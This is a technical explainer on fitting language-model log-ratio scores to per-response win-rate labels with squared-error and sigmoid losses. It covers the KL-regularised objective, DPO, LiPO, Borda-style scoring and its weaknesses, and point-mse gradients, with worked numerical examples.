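# Pointwise squared-error and sigmoid cross-entropy losses for per-response preference scores in language-model alignment

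## Training a language model on scored responses

A language model trained only to predict text continues a question the way its training documents tended to, often without answering it. Developers therefore train it further on judgements of its output. People, or a second model standing in for them, compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes the preferred answers more probable. Most methods use these comparisons directly, raising the probability of one answer relative to another. It is also possible to convert the comparisons into a score for each answer, such as the share of comparisons it wins, and fit the model to each score separately. The two basic losses for this are mean squared error and sigmoid cross-entropy, both long used in statistics. Because a language model outputs probabilities rather than scores for its answers, developers must first choose which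 function of those probabilities to fit to the scores.

### Prompts, responses and policies

The text that goes into the model is the prompt, $x$, and the text that comes out is the response, $y$. The model produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

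$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

These products are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and one twice as long has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, regardless of quality. The raw probability of a response therefore mostly reflects its length and the rarity of its words. The ratio of this probability to the one another model gives the same response is much more informative, because most of the effect of length and vocabulary cancels.

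Preference training compares the model being trained with a second model, which is nearly always the one training started from. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, $\pi$, a reinforcement learning term that means a rule for choosing actions. The starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe it as a baseline that stays frozen while the policy changes. At the first step of training the two models are identical, so the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is exactly 1 for every response.

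### The objective and its exact solution

A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a number, with higher numbers for better responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, this function is a reward model, usually another language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train the policy to produce responses with a high reward.

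Maximising the reward and nothing else goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy free to move anywhere will drift away from such text, or collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

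The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The full objective also averages over prompts, but each prompt can be solved separately, so we consider only one here. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio from the last section, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes.

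This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before anyone applied it to chat models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spells out the same one line by line. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from the policy, so they combine into one average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

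$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution, since it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the normalising constant, also called the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(x)}$$

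The quantity to minimise is then $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is $\pi^*$: the reference policy, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. (The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution whatever. A real network can only approximate the result.)

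A toy case helps. Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at $\beta = 0.5$ | $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.179 | −0.514 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.292 | −0.014 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.529 | 0.486 | 0.990 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy favours C but still gives the other responses some probability. Its objective value, the average reward minus the penalty, is 0.514. The unchanged reference policy would score 0.35, and always answering C would score only 0.195, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is weak enough that the optimal policy almost always answers C.

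B is the instructive row. Its reward is positive, well above A's, and yet at $\beta = 0.5$ its probability falls slightly. What decides whether a response gains or loses is how its reward compares with a threshold that belongs to the prompt. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward shows what that threshold is. With the $x$ and $y$ left out for brevity, the result is

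$$r = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z$$

Here $\beta \log Z(x)$ is 0.514, slightly more than B's reward of 0.5. Rearranging the equation shows that, under the optimal policy, each response's $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals its reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) call this difference the calibrated target in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*.

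Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change the last three columns, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ would also rise by 10. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

In the toy case, $Z(x)$ is a sum of three terms. For a real model, the sum runs over every possible text, so it can't be computed directly. Estimating it from samples takes a lot of compute, and for several years this kept people from using the closed form to train models.

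### How DPO removes the constant

The way around $Z(x)$ came from the form of the data. Human judgements mostly arrive as pairs: for a prompt $x$, a person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. The usual model of such choices is the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength, here the reward, and that the probability of preferring one to the other depends on the difference. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, then

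$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising $-\log\sigma$ of the reward difference, averaged over the pairs.

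Rafailov and colleagues put the two results together. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the expression above, a log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same constant, and the subtraction removes it. The log-ratios remain. Since everything later rests on this quantity, it deserves its own symbol, the log-ratio score:

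$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference policy, negative when less, and zero for every response at the start. With $y_w$ for the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ for the other, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data. The table allows a check. C and A have rewards of 1 and 0, and the optimal scores for $\beta = 0.5$ are 0.486 and −0.514. The difference is 1 either way, and so is the predicted preference of 73%, although neither score equals the corresponding reward.

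This substitution makes training much simpler, because the developer doesn't have to train a separate reward model or sample from the policy during training. Each gradient step needs only four log-probabilities per pair. The step pushes the score of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes harder when the current scores have the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function has an equivalent that some policy can express as a log-ratio score. This equivalent is the calibrated target, which yields the same preferences and the same optimal policy as the original. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among those whose developers later used DPO or a variant of it.

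A drawback of DPO is that it controls only the gap between two scores. If the policy raises or lowers both by the same amount, the loss doesn't change. According to Lambert, both responses tend to become less probable in practice, the rejected one by more.

### Losses from web search

Preference data can consist of longer lists of responses as well as pairs. Sampling several responses to one prompt takes little compute, and a person who has already read a long prompt can rank five responses to it with little extra effort. Training on such a list, which may include a score for each response, requires choosing a loss.

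Web search faced this problem much earlier. A search engine has a query and a set of candidate documents, and a ranking model scores each document so that they can be sorted. Learning to rank, the field that studies how to train such models, has developed many losses. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, applies losses from this field to language models. It treats the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents, and it uses the log-ratio score $s$ as the ranking score. Each response also has a label between 0 and 1, its preference score $\psi$, which in the paper's main experiments is its average chance of beating the responses in its list. A loss is then any function that takes the labels and scores and returns a number to minimise.

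Learning to rank sorts its losses into three kinds, and Liu and colleagues keep the division:

- A pointwise loss is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the score and label of one response.
- A pairwise loss depends on the scores only through differences between two responses to the same prompt.
- In a listwise loss, the contribution of each response depends on the whole list.

Liu and colleagues show that DPO is equivalent to a standard pairwise ranking loss on a list of two responses. They object that nearly all the methods then used for language models, pairwise or listwise, discard the label values and keep only the order. A loss that uses only the order treats a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, which has a clear winner and a clear loser, the same as a list with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is close to a three-way tie.

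Pointwise losses use the score values directly. Liu and colleagues included two in their study, point-mse and point-sigmoid. The first is the squared difference between $\psi$ and $s$. The second passes $s$ through the sigmoid and takes the cross-entropy between the result and $\psi$, as if each response were a separate yes-or-no question with a fractional answer. Both ranked at the bottom of the paper's comparison. DPO cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$ by subtracting one response's score from another's, but these two losses neither make that subtraction nor include the term in the target.

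### Two meanings of "pointwise"

The word "pointwise" is also used in this literature for reward models that score one response at a time, even when they are trained on pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team fitted two kinds of reward model to human preferences. The model they call pairwise takes two responses together and predicts which is better. The model they call pointwise takes a single response and outputs a number, but it is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

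Nie and colleagues correctly use "pointwise" to describe what goes into the model. It is also normal to train such a model with a pairwise loss. Xiao and Zhu observe that in RLHF generally, developers train the reward model to rank pairs and then apply it to each response on its own. From here on, "pointwise" describes the loss. Pointwise and pairwise losses can be distinguished by adding the same constant to the scores of all the responses to a prompt. This leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, including that of Meta's "pointwise" reward model, but generally changes point-mse and point-sigmoid because they compare each score with a fixed label.

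## Win-rate scores for single responses

Both pointwise losses need a label for each response, but human judgements and the models that imitate them mostly compare two responses. To produce these labels, LiPO compares each response in a list with every other and assigns it its average result across these comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sample $K = 8$ responses from the reference policy, a 770-million-parameter Google T5 model that they have already fine-tuned on good answers. They draw each token from only the 40 most likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Because these settings narrow the distribution, the eight responses can easily be similar.

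A second, larger T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, then compares the responses. Liu and colleagues call it a reward-ranking model, although it doesn't assign rewards to individual responses. They trained it on human preference data to take a prompt and two responses, marked A and B, and output the letter of the better one. They use the probability of the output "A" as the estimated chance that the first response is preferred.

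The estimates fill the win matrix $\Psi$, which has $K$ rows and $K$ columns. The entry $\Psi_{ki}$ is the probability that response $k$ beats response $i$, and the preference score of response $k$ is the average of its row:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Psi_{ki}$$

The sum includes $i = k$, where a response is compared with itself. Liu and colleagues set this entry to 1/2 in their experiment with human rankings, and 1/2 is the natural value here too.

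With 1/2 on the diagonal, the scores of every list average exactly 1/2. The two entries for a pair, $\Psi_{ki}$ and $\Psi_{ik}$, sum to one, because one of the two responses must win. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the diagonal adds $K/2$, so the whole matrix sums to $K^2/2$. Its average entry is therefore 1/2, and so is the average score. (A network that reads the responses in order may give probabilities that don't quite sum to one when the order is reversed. Averaging over both orders fixes this.)

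The diagonal also limits the range of scores. In a list of eight responses, one certain to beat the other seven scores $7.5/8 = 0.9375$, and one certain to lose to them scores $0.5/8 = 0.0625$. For a list of $K$ responses, scores lie between $1/(2K)$ and $1 - 1/(2K)$.

Here is a full example with four responses, which later sections use again:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Score $\psi$ |
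|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.275 |

A beats the three other responses 80% of the time on average, but counting the match against itself lowers its score to 0.725. Some methods leave that match out. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, divides the wins by $K - 1$, which would give these four responses scores of 0.8, 0.567, 0.433 and 0.2. Including the self-match keeps the order the same but multiplies each score's distance from 1/2 by $(K-1)/K$, a reduction of a quarter in a list of four and an eighth in a list of eight. This doesn't affect a loss that uses only the order, but it does affect a pointwise loss, which fits the values.

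When people have ranked the responses and there are no pairwise probabilities, Liu and colleagues use 1 if response $k$ ranks above response $i$ and 0 if it ranks below. The response in place $r$ then scores $(K - r + \tfrac12)/K$. They tried this on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings, keeping the roughly 2,600 training prompts that had exactly three ranked responses. Each prompt gets the same three labels, 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the labels add no information beyond the ranking.

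### What the scores keep and what they erase

When the matrix contains probabilities, the scores add information beyond the order of the responses. They distinguish Liu and colleagues' two example lists, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which have the same order. However, the first list exaggerates the possible spread. Scores for three responses must lie between 1/6 and 5/6, so the widest possible spread is about (0.83, 0.50, 0.17). A score of 0.99 requires a list of at least 50 responses.

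The scores don't reflect how good the list is as a whole. Suppose the policy answers one prompt with four excellent responses and another with four useless ones, and within each list the responses beat each other with the probabilities in the table. Both lists get the labels 0.725, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.275, so the best useless response has a higher label than three of the excellent ones.

The averaging also discards how each response compares with each of the others. For eight responses, $\Psi$ contains 28 independent probabilities, one per pair, but the eight scores have only seven degrees of freedom because their average is fixed. Whether the 21 lost degrees of freedom matter depends on how consistently the preferences rank the responses.

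### An old voting rule

The average win rate is a Borda count, a rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century for elections in which each voter ranks the candidates. A candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Dividing the candidate's total by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the probability that a random voter ranks it above a random rival.

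Anyone who trains a reward model on pairs is already using this rule, at least approximately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fix a prompt, let each response have its own reward $r$ with no network to constrain it, and suppose that the true win probabilities are known and every pair counts equally. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for each response $k$,

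$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sigma(r_k - r_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\Psi_{ki} = \psi_k$$

The left side rises with $r_k$, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher $\psi$. This holds even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. A real reward model must share its parameters among all responses and prompts, so the two orderings can differ. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

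Liu and colleagues justify their scores by citing Shah and Wainwright (2015). *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* studies the same quantity, including the diagonal, and interprets it as the probability of beating an item drawn at random from the list. Part of Shah and Wainwright's argument is that ranking by this quantity agrees with other models. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and one item is stronger than another, the stronger item does better against every opponent, so it has the higher average. The same is true under strong stochastic transitivity, a looser assumption that requires only some ordering in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent.

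Shah and Wainwright prove that counting wins recovers the highest-scoring items from as few comparisons as any method could, up to a constant factor, with no assumption about the win probabilities. In simulations with 500 items, they compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm built on the Bradley–Terry model. Both identified the top 125 items exactly when the data followed that model. When they mixed two groups of people with opposite tastes, or added one item that always beat the first quarter of the items and always lost to the rest, counting still succeeded, but Spectral MLE often or always failed.

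These simulations support counting less than they appear to, because Shah and Wainwright define the right answer as the items with the highest average win rate. A method that estimates something else will miss those items when the two measures disagree. Their test with crowd workers is fairer, because the tasks, such as judging which of two piano keys is higher, had answers that didn't depend on this definition. Counting made fewer errors there too. The theorem shows that win rates are easy to estimate, but not whether they are the right thing to estimate when preferences have no underlying order.

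(A warning about names: Shah and Wainwright call their algorithm Copeland counting, and note that it is a special case of the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues use "Copeland" for a different rule, which counts how many opponents a response beats by a majority and ignores the margins.)

### Cycles, duplicates and weak opponents

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Each row of the preference matrix then contains 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so all three responses score 1/2. Three equally good responses would also score 1/2 each, so the scores don't distinguish strong cyclic preferences from indifference.

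Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Cycles don't disappear when a language model does the judging. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. Most of the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise around a single ordering could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better. The study didn't test a judge trained for the purpose, like LiPO's, but the result is a reason to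 look at $\Psi$ before averaging it.

A different problem is that duplicates change the scores of other responses even when preferences between the responses stay the same. Adding an exact copy of D to the four responses above gives A, B and C another weak opponent, which raises C's score from 0.45 to 0.50 and A's from 0.725 to 0.76. Adding a copy of A instead lowers C's score to 0.40.

The order stays the same in that example, but it can change in others. Suppose there are three responses, P, Q and R, where P beats each of the others with probability 0.6 and Q beats R with probability 0.75. P scores 0.567 and Q scores 0.55. Adding a copy of R raises P's score to 0.575 and Q's to 0.60, so Q ranks first even though P still beats every other response with probability 0.6.

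Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, produced this effect in a trained reward model. They had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and also play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After they added near-copies of existing answers, the top topic was art. Their remedy is a weighted win rate,

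$$\psi^w_k = \sum_i w_i \Psi_{ki}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to response $i$ than to any other in the list. Two near-copies divide one share between them. Training with these weights left the rewards almost unchanged when the copies arrived. The catch is that someone has to decide what "closer" means, usually by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Procaccia and colleagues also say that they built the case to show the problem, so it is no evidence of how common the problem is.

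Duplicates should count if the score is meant to measure how a response compares with what the policy usually writes, because an answer that appears three times in eight samples is a typical opponent and should get more weight. If the score is meant to measure quality instead, the extra weight is an artifact of sampling.

The most serious of these weaknesses is that a response's score depends on the strength of its opponents, so a mediocre response can get a high label when the others in its list are bad. C is a middling response that beats D 70% of the time and A 20%. It would score 0.65 in a list with three responses as weak as D, but 0.275 in a list with three as strong as A.

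Any score based on preference data alone requires the developer to choose opponents. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require such an evaluation to rise with the probability of being preferred and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They show that only win rates against a chosen distribution of opponents meet both requirements, though an increasing function may first rescale each probability. A score that didn't depend on opponents would need information from outside the comparisons. LiPO's choice is at least consistent, since all the opponents come from the reference policy. But that policy answers some prompts much better than others, so a score of 0.7 doesn't represent the same quality on every prompt.

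### Ratings, rewards and quantiles

Other labels for single responses can look like win rates, especially when rescaled to between 0 and 1. A rating from 1 to 10 uses a fixed scale, so all eight responses to a prompt can receive a 9. Dividing by 10 gives eight labels of 0.9, whereas eight win rates must average 0.5.

A raw reward from a model trained on pairs has no upper limit, and its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. So a response with a reward of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another.

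The closest relative of the win rate is the quantile. Matrenok and colleagues define the quantile reward of a response as the share of samples from the reference policy whose reward is no higher than its own:

$$\mathcal{R}_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big\{r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big\}$$

Each comparison here is scored 0 or 1. If A, B, C and D were the four reference samples, ordered from highest to lowest reward, their quantiles would be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, even if their rewards were nearly tied. A response's quantile within a list is close to the label that LiPO computes from human rankings, which for these four would be 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The quantile is higher by $1/(2K)$ because it counts a response's match against itself as a full win.

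Quantiles lose the margins but have a known distribution. If the rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference samples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, which is useful in training. Win rates, by contrast, bunch more tightly around 1/2 when the responses are similar.

| Label | Measured against | If every response in the list improves equally | If the responses become more alike, in the same order |
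|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate $\psi$ | The responses in the list | No change | Moves towards 1/2 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | A fixed scale | Rises | Gaps shrink |
| Reward from a model trained on pairs | An arbitrary zero for each prompt | Not determined by the comparisons | Gaps shrink |
| Quantile | Fixed samples from the reference policy | Rises, up to 1 | No change while the order among the samples holds |

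The entry "no change" for the win rate means that, when the list comes from the policy in training, the win rate can stay flat while the responses improve, because their opponents improve too. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long reports with rewards from tournaments among their own responses, warns against using the reward curve to judge whether training has converged. Progress has to be measured with a separate evaluation.

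### Errors in the scores

The judge's mistakes are one source of error. On held-out human comparisons, Liu and colleagues' reward-ranking model picked the preferred summary 73.23% of the time and the preferred dialogue reply 69.75% of the time. Some of this disagreement surely arises because people disagree with each other, but not all of it. Averaging a row reduces errors that are independent across comparisons, but it doesn't reduce a bias that affects every comparison. If the judge overrates long responses, every entry in a long response's row will be too high.

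If the entries come from human votes, the scores also have sampling error. With one vote per pair in the four-response example, the difference between B's score and C's has a standard error of 0.33, more than three times the true difference of 0.10. About 43 votes on each of the six pairs would reduce the standard error to half the difference and the risk of putting the two in the wrong order to about 2%. Shah and Wainwright's theorem, which covers the worst case and allows a far smaller risk of error, would require more than 2,200 votes per pair. Both calculations require many votes when scores are close. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends the theory to judges who rank several items at a time, and the reliability of the selection again depends on the gap between the last item selected and the next one.

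The opponents are a sample as well. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a response's win rate against a policy as its average probability of beating a response sampled from that policy, and estimates it with the average over $K$ samples. In these terms, $\psi$ estimates the win rate from $K - 1$ other responses and one match of the response against itself. If a response's win probabilities against different opponents have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with seven opponents is about 0.08. The match against itself adds a small bias towards 1/2. In a list of eight, a response with a true win rate of 0.9 scores 0.85 on average.

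Longer lists reduce both problems but require many more comparisons. Eight responses make 28 pairs, 16 make 120 and 64 make 2,016. Liu and colleagues make these comparisons only once, before training starts, and suggest that future work might reconstruct the scores from a subset of them. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem for methods that generate new responses during training. *ArenaRL* calls the full round robin intractable for large groups and uses it only as a standard for judging tournaments that need fewer comparisons.

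Tournaments that use less compute vary in how well they work. In one comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*, training with a knockout between pairs of responses gave an overall quality score of 52.28 after the first pass through the data, compared with 46.25 for rewards from pairwise comparison. A version in which responses competed in groups of four and two advanced from each group scored only 42.60.

### What pairwise data can recover

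Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a set of comparisons encodes, for each pair that occurs in it, the probability that one response beats the other, and they derive what a Bradley–Terry model recovers from these probabilities. The model can represent them exactly if the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are always a ratio $h(y)/h(y')$ of two positive numbers, one per response. In the four-response example, A beats B with odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 2, so under the model A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.778. The probability in the table is 0.8, so the fit is close but not exact.

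When the probabilities don't have this form, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. Two datasets with identical preferences can therefore produce different rewards. Pukdee and colleagues also find that learning takes fewer comparisons when the comparisons link the responses well. If annotators had compared A only with B and C only with D, there would be no way to place A and B relative to C and D. LiPO avoids both problems by comparing all pairs equally often, but the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of responses.

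Such comparisons can't show how much people care, however many are collected. Halpern and colleagues explain why with populations that make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose that half of the annotators value a response 3 points more than its rival and half value it 1 point less, and that each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The response wins 61% of the time, and its average advantage is 1 point. If every annotator instead valued it 0.45 points more, it would also win 61% of the time, so its score $\psi$ would be the same. A score of exactly 1/2 can mean that nobody has a preference or that two halves of the population have strong, opposite preferences.

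High scores therefore go to responses that most people find acceptable against most alternatives. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic objection that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Favoring broadly acceptable responses may be a sensible compromise for many everyday prompts, but it is still a choice about whose preferences count and how much, and more comparisons of the same kind can't settle it. Slightly richer data can help, because under some structural assumptions two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of tastes in the population, while one is not.

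## Mean squared error on each score

With a label for every response, the simplest thing to do is to train the policy until its log-ratio scores equal the labels. For one prompt with $K$ responses, the loss that Liu and colleagues call point-mse is

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\psi_k - s_k)^2, \qquad s_k = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}$$

Here $\psi_k$ is the preference score of response $k$, which is fixed during training, and $s_k$ is the response's log-ratio score, which changes with the policy. The full loss averages $L$ over prompts. $L$ is zero only when $s_k = \psi_k$ for every response.

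The four responses from the win-rate table have labels of 0.725, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.275. All four scores are zero before training, so the loss starts at the sum of the squared labels, 1.106.

### Why square the error

Labels are noisy, and squared error handles noise in a convenient way. Suppose that each label comes from a single human vote, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and that a response wins 70% of the time. For any score $s$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

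$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\psi - s)^2\right] = \text{Var}(\psi) + \left(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - s\right)^2$$

The score has no effect on the variance of the votes, so the best choice is $s = \mathbb{E}[\psi] = 0.7$, the average label. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the same result by differentiation and shows that the absolute error $|\psi - s|$ leads to the median instead. The median of these votes is 1, so with absolute error a 70% favourite would get the same score as a certain winner. (A training set usually contains each response only once. The averaging then happens across similar responses, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them.)

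Squared error also follows from assuming that each label equals the score plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\tau^2$. The negative log-probability of the label is then $(\psi - s)^2/2\tau^2$ plus a constant, so minimising the squared error gives the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Matrenok and colleagues justify their own squared-error loss this way, arguing that the central limit theorem makes the noise in the target roughly Gaussian.

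The argument is weaker for win rates. A label in a list of eight averages only seven real comparisons. When the comparisons are votes, the variance of the noise isn't fixed, since it is largest for labels near 1/2 and shrinks towards the extremes. The errors within a list also aren't independent, because the labels always sum to $K/2$, so an error that raises one has to lower another. The first argument assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, so these problems don't affect it, and it seems the better reason for using squared error here.

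### The gradient pushes every response up

Differentiating the loss with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = 2(s_k - \psi_k)$$

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. At the start of training, every $s_k$ is zero and the gradient is $-2\psi_k$, which is −1.45, −1.10, −0.90 and −0.55 for A, B, C and D. All four gradients are negative, so the loss pushes up D's probability, though less strongly than A's, even though D loses to each of the other three at least 70% of the time.

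The same thing happens with any list of win rates, because the labels are all positive. Under the optimal policy, by contrast, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. For the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, that threshold is about 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$, so only about the top 23% of the reference policy's responses should gain probability.

The network's parameters, $\theta$, make the picture more concrete. The chain rule turns the gradient on the scores into a step in the direction

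$$-\nabla_\theta L = 2\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\psi_k - s_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_k|x)$$

With all scores at zero, this has the same direction as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the $K$ responses, with each response weighted by its label. In LiPO, those responses are sampled from the reference policy, so the model begins by imitating its own answers, including the bad ones. A has only 2.6 times the weight of D. The scores may not all rise, since a step that makes one response more probable can make another less probable.

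Later in training the gradient can change sign. If A's score climbs to 1, its gradient becomes $2(1 - 0.725) = 0.55$, and the loss pushes the score down even though A is the best response in the list. Squared error penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, whereas DPO never lowers the score of a pair's winner for being too far ahead.

### What the targets require of the probabilities

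A score is hard to judge by eye because it is a logarithm multiplied by a small number. Setting $s_k = \psi_k$ and solving for the ratio of probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)} = \exp\left(\frac{\psi_k}{\beta}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. To fit a label of 0.5, which means an average response, exactly, the policy then needs a ratio of $e^{10}$, making the response about 22,000 times more likely than the reference policy does. The table gives the ratios for the four-response example.

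| Response | Label $\psi$ | Target ratio at $\beta = 0.05$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ | At $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 2.0 million | 1,408 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.55 | 59,874 | 245 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.45 | 8,103 | 90 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.275 | 245 | 16 | 1.7 |

In a list of eight, a response certain to lose every comparison has a label of 0.0625. At LiPO's $\beta$, fitting that label exactly would make the response 3.5 times as likely as it is under the reference model, and fitting the label of a response certain to win every comparison would make that response 139 million times as likely.

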